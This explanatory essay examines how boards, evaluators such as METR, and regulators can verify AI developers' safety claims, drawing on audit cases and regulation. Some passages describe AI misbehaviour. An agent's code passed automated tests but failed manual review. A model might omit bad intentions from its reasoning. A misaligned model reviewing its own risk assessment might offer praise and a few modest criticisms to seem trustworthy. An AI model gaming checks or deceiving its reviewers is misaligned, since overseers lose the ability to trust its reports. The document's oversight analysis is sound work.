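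Harder tasks leave room for improvement to show, but they also bring new errors, because whether an evaluation is judged useful depends on the judge. Automated scoring avoids that problem but can miss what a person would notice. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI agent that METR tested on a small set of real software tasks often wrote code that passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. Adding more automated tests of the same kind might only have strengthened the false impression that the code was good. Models write much better code now, but a board that sees perfect scores should still ask whether anyone has scored the work in another way.

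### One claim and all five techniques

Suppose an AI developer tells its board that "our safeguards cover all model traffic". The dashboard shows that the filter covered 17 million of 17 million exchanges last week, or 100%. The company's models actually answered 20 million, and three things are wrong:

- The dashboard leaves out a voice app that the company launched in the spring. It handles 3 million exchanges a week, and the filter doesn't run on it. This is a gap in scope, like the one that kept Anthropic's classifiers off its contractor platforms for eleven months.
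- The filter has been off on the document service since a crash twelve days ago. The safety lead knows, but has kept reporting the service's usual million exchanges as covered because a repair is due. This is a false report.
- On the other 16 million exchanges, the software counts an exchange as covered when it sends it to the filter. In 5% of cases, or 800,000, the filter takes too long and the exchange goes through without a verdict. Nobody has noticed this faulty measure.

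The filter therefore classified 15.2 million of 20 million exchanges, or 76%. The five techniques would reveal different parts of the problem.

| Technique | False report (document service) | Faulty measure (slow filter) | Gap in scope (voice app) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the definition | Unlikely to find it | Gives a hint, because the definition counts exchanges "sent to" the filter | Finds it if the reviewer asks which products are new |
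| Recomputing the figure | Finds the missing verdicts, but not who knew | Finds it by counting verdicts | Finds it if the total includes the app |
| Skip-level interviews | Likely to find it, and who knew | Finds it only if someone distrusts the dashboard | Finds it if the auditor speaks to the voice team |
| Deep dive | Finds it with one test message | Finds it with enough test messages | Finds it if the examiner lists every product |
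| Comparing coverage with harmful answers | May show that something is wrong | May show that something is wrong | May show that something is wrong, if reviewers read the app's conversations |

A board with limited time should start with the definition. Reading it takes an hour or two, and without it nobody knows what the other techniques should measure. In this case, the reviewer would learn from it to ask about new products and to find out what happens after the software sends an exchange to the filter.

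The checker should recompute the figure next, because one division can expose all three faults. Dividing the number of recorded verdicts by the number of exchanges the models answered gives 76%. By product, the result is 0% for both the voice app and the document service, and 95% for everything else. If the claim were "very low risk" instead of a number, interviews would be the better second step.

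The auditor can then interview a few engineers from each product where the figures disagree. Those on the document service will probably mention the crash and when they told the safety lead. The board needs their account, and the messages that back it up, to know that the recomputed zero was a false report rather than an innocent mistake.

A deep dive takes the most expert time, so it makes sense to save it for whatever remains unexplained, which here is the 5% of messages that get no verdict. A single test message has a 95% chance of getting a verdict, which would make the filter look sound. By the rule of three, the examiner needs about 60 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one go through without a verdict.

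Comparing coverage with harmful answers works better as a routine check than as a step in this sequence. Reviewers can read a random sample of conversations every week, and finding a harmful answer that reached a user while coverage was 100% would be a reason to start the other checks. If harmful answers are rare, months could pass before one appears in the sample.

The board should also check that its techniques don't all miss the same things. If the recomputation and the deep dive both take their list of products from billing records, and the voice app is free, both will miss it and agree on the wrong total. One of them should start from the cloud provider's invoices, which include the app's computing costs whether or not users pay for it.

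## Who appoints the checker, and what the checker may see and publish

The safety lead in the last example had been reporting a broken filter as working. Suppose the same person had also hired the auditor, written the list of products to examine and kept the right to edit the findings. The auditor could apply every technique correctly and still give the board a green rating, because the document service would not be on the list.

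### Five parts of independence

A checker can be independent in some ways and dependent in others. Five arrangements matter:

- Appointment: who chooses the checker, and who can end the job.
- Pay: who provides the money, and whether it depends on what the checker finds.
- Access: which records, systems and staff the checker can reach without going through the people under examination.
- Control of method: who decides on the questions, the samples and the tests.
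- Freedom to publish: who can delay, cut or block the findings, and whether the checker may disclose that someone did.

Checkers with more access often have less independence. An employee can open almost any file, but the company controls their salary and promotion. Gray Swan, which tests released models from outside, picks its own tests and publishes the results, but it can't see unreleased models or monitoring logs.

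### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that it matters how checkers are appointed and paid comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many had to commission a yearly pollution audit from a private firm. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a new auditing system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly moved 233 of 473 factories to the new system for two years and left the others under the old one. The new system assigned auditors to factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the sites. In the second year, auditors whose readings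 had proved more accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their emissions. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Even if all the reported violators were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 factories in every 100 that had a green audit, or 56%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as you would expect if auditors wanted to please their clients.

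Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, that would move a typical factory from the middle of the old range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest factories, which faced the heaviest penalties, made the largest cuts. Better reporting reduced pollution partly because the regulator could punish the violations it revealed.

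The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have had little effect if the factories had still paid the auditors, and central payment might have had little effect without the repeat visits. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

An AI regulator could copy the central fund fairly easily by charging each developer a levy and hiring evaluators with the money. Random assignment would be harder because only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Gujarat had many audit firms that could measure chimney emissions in much the same way.

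### Wells Fargo's internal auditors

Auditors who report to the board can still miss a problem. Between 2009 and 2016, employees of the US bank Wells Fargo opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised, largely to meet sales targets. The bank's head of internal audit, David Julian, answered to the board's audit committee.

In 2017 the bank's independent directors published an investigation of the scandal. They found that the auditors had generally judged the controls for detecting and handling sales abuses to be effective, but had not tried to find out why the abuses kept happening. These green ratings had a gap in scope, because an auditor could truthfully report that the bank investigated complaints and dismissed offenders while the sales targets went on producing new ones. The outcome was plainly red, since the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for such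 conduct over roughly five years. Comparing that number with the favourable audit ratings would have shown the pattern that HSE associates with an ineffective safeguard.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which also supervised JPMorgan, brought charges in 2020 against Julian and against Paul McLinko, who led the audits of the retail bank. It accused both men of failing to plan audits that would detect the misconduct and of failing to escalate it, and McLinko of lacking independence from the business he audited. In January 2025, after a contested hearing, the OCC ordered Julian to pay $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million. Federal law allows people to challenge such agency decisions in an appeals court.

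Few other checkers have faced personal penalties for missing something. The threat of a penalty may make auditors more willing to offend a powerful colleague, but it could also make them write narrower, safer reports or discourage talented people from taking the job.

### Internal audit at AI developers

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues for such departments in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). He uses the "three lines" model from corporate governance. At an AI developer, the first line would be the team that builds and runs the biological filter. The second would be the risk staff who set standards for the filter and monitor it. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of both and reports to the board.

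Schuett argues that internal auditors could identify safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate view of the risks and receive concerns from whistleblowers. He concedes that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on having people who can recognise a bad practice.

The objection about expertise is weaker for some claims than for others. An auditor doesn't need to understand neural networks to notice that the models answered 13 million exchanges while the filter scored 10 million. Judging whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test is much harder, and the few people who can do it mostly work for developers or specialist evaluators. An internal auditor can hire a specialist evaluator for a particular question and still control the scope and the report to the board.

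Capture is harder to solve, as Wells Fargo illustrates. Auditors eat lunch with the people they audit, may later want a job in the business, and need managers' cooperation every week. A board can help by deciding the chief auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal itself, and by meeting the auditor without executives present.

Little public information is available about developers' internal checks. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote an internal review of the 2025 pilot risk report, and METR saw an unredacted draft. The team's review is useful internal criticism, but it may not amount to an internal audit. In 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee of directors, which can delay a release. Such a committee needs its own staff to test what managers tell it. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have the internal audit departments normal for large listed companies.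 These departments developed mainly to check accounts and legal compliance, and outsiders can't tell how closely they examine claims about model safety.

Anthropic's planned share sale may not settle the matter either. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq does not, and neither exchange requires auditors to examine AI safeguards.

### What outside evaluators may see

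METR has worked with Anthropic under several sets of terms in little more than a year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the earliest set in detail. In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team its draft report, both with and without the planned redactions, and the two sides discussed it in a shared Slack channel. METR replied with an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one.

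One assumption concerned the model's written reasoning. If training had penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, it might have learned to leave them out, and innocent-looking reasoning would then be weak evidence of good intentions. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible pressure of this kind, and it may well have said so in good faith. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, so it revised parts of the report.

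METR had less success checking the answers with staff. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but by the time the review appeared, METR had interviewed only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into the newer model. METR had asked Anthropic to let its own staff see the completed checklist, which would give hundreds of people the chance to spot a wrong answer.

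During this process Anthropic fixed many of the faults that METR found. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, a few of them new. This probably made the risk report better, but readers of the final documents can't see how good the company's first draft was. For the February 2026 report, METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and told readers to refer to the original, which shows what the company got wrong before any corrections.

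A document without redactions can still leave out important evidence, with no blacked-out text to show readers that something is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic had requested no specific redactions from that section in February, although the section's argument relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR did not assess whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate.

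### From a veto to redactions

In October 2026 Anthropic widened METR's access and gave up its veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like" and intended to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six people received company equipment and a workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. On the French technology site Clubic, Boero (2026) emphasised the new freedom to publish, writing in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company will not be able to silence the evaluators.

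A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) gives each of them an agreed scope. The main differences are as follows:

| Arrangement | What the evaluator could see | What the company could do to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report | Drafts, internal evidence, written answers, calls with staff | Review the text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement |
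| METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section | Only the internal version of the report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| METR at Anthropic under the October 2026 terms | Internal tools and systems, with employee-like access | Require narrow redactions, but not veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors from November 2026 | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

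Anthropic made no changes to the 2025 review and no redactions to the one by Jurkovic and colleagues, but even an unused veto can affect what a reviewer writes. METR's account of the 2025 terms is reassuring. It says both sides understood the publication review as a way to prevent leaks, and that METR changed none of its conclusions or tone because of it. However, both reviews agreed that the risks were low or very low, and a company would be most tempted to use a veto after a review that found the opposite.

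OpenAI's power to request delays could matter a good deal. If a developer replaces its main model every three months, a warning delayed by three months appears after customers have moved to the next model. The agreed scopes could matter more, because an assessor hired to study how well a monitor resists attack may never ask which clusters the monitor covers.

METR has also worked under terms between these extremes. For the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each received a private report. They could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public version, but had "no editorial control" over that version. METR's earlier report on GPT-5 was also reviewed before publication, and METR redacted details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on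 an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that none of this affected the conclusions, and considered the review reasonable because the document was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

Anthropic gives METR's six staff more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture. A director who hears that "independent evaluators" reviewed a safeguard should ask which evaluators did so and on what terms. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in remarks reported by EconoTimes that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

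### Who pays the evaluators, and whom they know

Anthropic's own criteria bar an independent evaluator from holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first criterion, but whether it meets the second depends on how much weight one gives to free use of AI models and to social ties.

METR reports that developers have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. It uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR takes no cash from developers, but Gyges argues that tokens have cash value and that accepting large quantities of them is incompatible with independence. A developer could also slow METR's other research by supplying fewer tokens.

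The same essay traces indirect links through donors. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, supported the organisation that METR split off from. It also funded a programme at the research institute RAND that later gave METR $10 million. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects the RAND money was meant for METR from the beginning, but admits having no proof. In August 2026, a note in METR's *Updates* put its new funding commitments over six months at around $71 million. If that total includes the RAND grant, the grant is about a seventh of it.

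METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accounting firm would normally have to keep people with close personal ties to a client off that client's audit. Applying the same rule strictly in AI safety might exclude many of the people who understand the subject, since the field is small and people move around within it. As a practical compromise, METR could publish its reviewers' ties to the company under review and keep the reviewers with the closest ties off the team.

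Gyges also thinks METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to oversee a company with thousands, and points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. This last objection is the hardest to answer. Gujarat's factories, by contrast, could not dismiss an auditor the regulator had assigned.

METR has called the evidence in one risk report inadequate and publicly objected to how another described the pace of research, which suggests that it doesn't simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. But in its reviews of October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, it agreed each time that the catastrophic risk in question was low or very low. This could mean that the risk really was low, or that METR felt free to criticise arguments but not to contradict a rating, so the record so far can't rule out that kind of pressure.

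### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR had its widest access when it estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic also removed more from this assessment than from any other METR assessment, redacting a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

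METR could publish its main conclusions freely and had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. It also warned that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions therefore matter more to readers, because another expert with the same material might have reached a different conclusion. Brinsa complains that the public received "the verdict without the evidence".

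On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. White called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

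Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that reasons for withholding material from the public did not justify withholding it from a committee engaged in scrutiny. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. If the evidence shows how the company uses its models to speed up research, publishing it could help competitors do the same, and a faster race might be more dangerous. But it isn't clear from this why nobody else may read the material in confidence. A parliamentary committee may be a poor choice, because it has few technical staff and many members. A second evaluator, bound by the same secrecy as METR, could read the redacted evidence and state whether it would have reached the same conclusion.

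In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to assess the redactions in the company's own risk report. METR considered whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether those reasons struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether any redaction mattered to its disagreements with the report. It found the redactions justified on balance, and persuaded Anthropic to summarise some of what it had removed. Someone other than METR and Anthropic could assess the November 2026 redactions by the same criteria.

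### Whether there is anything precise enough to check

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her personal views, argued in September that the debate about verification had started in the wrong place. She thinks developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore sees the most urgent need as much more and much better concrete evidence.

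She wants outside investigations to resemble science more than auditing. An auditor starts with the company's claim and tests it, whereas these investigators would form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and look for many kinds of evidence for and against them. They would publish as much of that evidence as possible, so that outside scientists would have to trust their honesty but not their judgement.

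Cotra expects three benefits. Developers could learn safety methods from one another, which is hard to do privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from fast progress, could join the debate about standards. Everyone could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

The first of these benefits conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, because Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence and Anthropic fears that they will. The conflict is smaller for some subjects than for others. Details of how a monitor failed would mostly help other companies fix their monitors, whereas details of how AI speeds up research would mostly help them go faster. But the pace of research is one of the risks that outsiders most want to assess, so the conflict remains there. Cotra accepts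 that companies' need to protect intellectual property rules out perfect transparency. She considers METR's report on the Hugging Face incident fairly successful in this respect. It explained its methods but not the prompts it had used.

Her argument applies less to many of the claims that turned out to be wrong in 2026, such as "This environment has no internet access" and "the classifiers run on every platform", which were precise enough to test in an afternoon. The Gujarat auditors could be checked for the same reason, because a technician could return with an instrument and take a reading. A board can have such claims audited now, while researchers work out how to measure the larger ones.

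### The Trust's unused power

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, could choose reviewers independently of the managers under review. For the August report, managers chose METR to review parts of it and agreed the terms. The Trust did not request another external review. It may have had good reasons, because METR's review was already under way and a second would have taken up the time of the same small group of experts. If the Trust commissioned a review from an evaluator it chose, that would be closer to the Gujarat system than anything Anthropic has tried. It would also help if the Trust first used its power to request a review on an uncontroversial report, because a first request during a crisis would look like an accusation.

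### When a model reviews its own risk assessment

Anthropic did commission one review of the August report from a Claude model, Mythos 5. The published report includes a section of the model's comments on the company's assessment of misalignment. The Next Web reported that Mythos 5 found part of the draft too reassuring and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident.

A model can read far more of a company's records in the time available than a human reviewer can, and it has no career to protect. But Mythos 5 was also one of the main models the section assessed for possible misalignment. Anthropic had trained it, chosen which records it could read and written its instructions. The company controlled all five parts of independence.

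The conflict makes Mythos 5's criticisms of the assessment more valuable than its praise. If the model were secretly misaligned, it would have a motive to call the assessment candid and faithful, so that praise adds very little. It would have less reason to point out that the evidence was more worrying than the draft suggested, and staff could look up the records behind its criticisms. The criticisms still don't show that the model disclosed everything it noticed, since a deceptive reviewer might offer a few modest ones to seem trustworthy.

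Anthropic could test such a reviewer by giving it drafts with planted errors, some making the model look safer than it is and others making it look more dangerous. If the reviewer caught most of the errors that overstate the danger but few of those that understate it, nobody should rely on its reassurance. Anthropic could also use another developer's openly available model as the reviewer and run it on its own machines. That reviewer would have no stake in the result, and Anthropic would not have to send secrets to a competitor.

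### What regulators can demand

European regulators have the broadest legal powers over frontier developers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

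The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. It also calls for someone, such as a head of internal audit, to be responsible for giving the board assurance about how the company manages severe risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused. Developers choose their own evaluators under the code, so it is weaker than the Act on who appoints the checker.

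California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure and doesn't require an outside audit. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and when they release a new model they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

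One of the law's provisions deals directly with watermelon reporting. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, which largely spares developers whose errors come from faulty measures or honest gaps in scope. This seems fair as a rule about punishment, but the law gives developers only a limited incentive to find out whether their green ratings are wrong.

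SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and justify the redactions as far as the reasons for them allow. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator should be able to examine it later.

Three proposals in the US Congress, none of them law, would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they would have access like METR's without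 needing an invitation.

#### Protection for staff who speak

A regulator often needs an insider to tell it which document to request. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to a manager able to act on it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter.

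This protection covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It may leave out an engineer on another team who notices that a flag has switched off a filter. It doesn't cover outside contractors, such as those on the platforms where Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley proposed broader nationwide protection in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of breaches of the AI Act.

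#### How bank examiners compare

Anthropic has likened METR's embedded staff to the examiners whom US regulators station inside large banks. The daily work may look similar, but the legal position is very different. The OCC chooses the examiners, and a bank can't remove them. A bank can sometimes change regulators by changing its type of licence, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did with its bank in 2007. Examiners can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question people under oath. The OCC can fine a bank, order it to change its practices and ban its executives from the industry.

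Banks pay for this supervision through compulsory fees to the OCC. As in Gujarat, the companies being examined provide the money but don't choose which examiner receives it. METR, by contrast, has to raise its funds from donors.

METR is freer to publish than bank examiners are. Examination reports are confidential, and a bank that discloses one without permission breaks the law. Customers and researchers normally can't read the findings, so they can't judge whether the examiners did their job. At Wells Fargo, the examiners failed to do it. The OCC's own review, published in 2017, found that its staff had known by January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the bank's sales incentives. The examiners had the legal power to trace those complaints to individual accounts but did not use it for years.
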